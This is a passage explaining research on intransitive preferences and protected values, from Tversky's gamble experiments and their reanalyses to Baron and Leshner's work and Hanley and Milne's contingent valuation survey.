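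Tversky first tested 18 students and selected eight who showed some tendency towards such cycles. Each of the eight then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over several weeks. Most usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning when comparing the two extremes. Because Tversky selected these students for this tendency, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

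Later analyses weakened even this conclusion. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne (1985) applied a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) pointed out that a person whose mood varies can produce a cycle without having cyclic preferences. Suppose someone ranks three gambles, from best to worst, as a, b, c on a third of days, b, c, a on another third, and c, a, b on the rest. Each daily ranking is transitive, but the person would choose a over b on two thirds of days, b over c on two thirds, and c over a on two thirds. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 people and updated prizes, and found that varying transitive rankings could explain nearly all of the choices.

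These experiments involve small sums of money, about which few people would claim absolute principles. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things that people say they would not trade for any benefit, such as human lives or ancient forests. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, 2000) tested how firmly people hold these values. Many participants stopped claiming that a value was absolute after trying to think of benefits great enough to justify sacrificing it. They were also more willing to accept trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely. A person with a true strict priority would refuse even then, so many protected values seem to be very large weights, or rules that people state without considering small risks.

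Environmental surveys show a similar pattern. Economists often ask people how much they would pay to protect a species or a landscape, and some refuse to name any sum because they think nature has a right to protection at any cost. *Ethical Beliefs and Behaviour in Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Hanley and Milne, 1996) describes a survey in which nearly everyone agreed that wildlife has such a right. Far fewer still agreed when protecting it would mean losing jobs or a substantial share of their own income. Some people did not change their answer for any of the losses mentioned, but they might have done so for a larger loss, or they may have been objecting to putting a price on nature.
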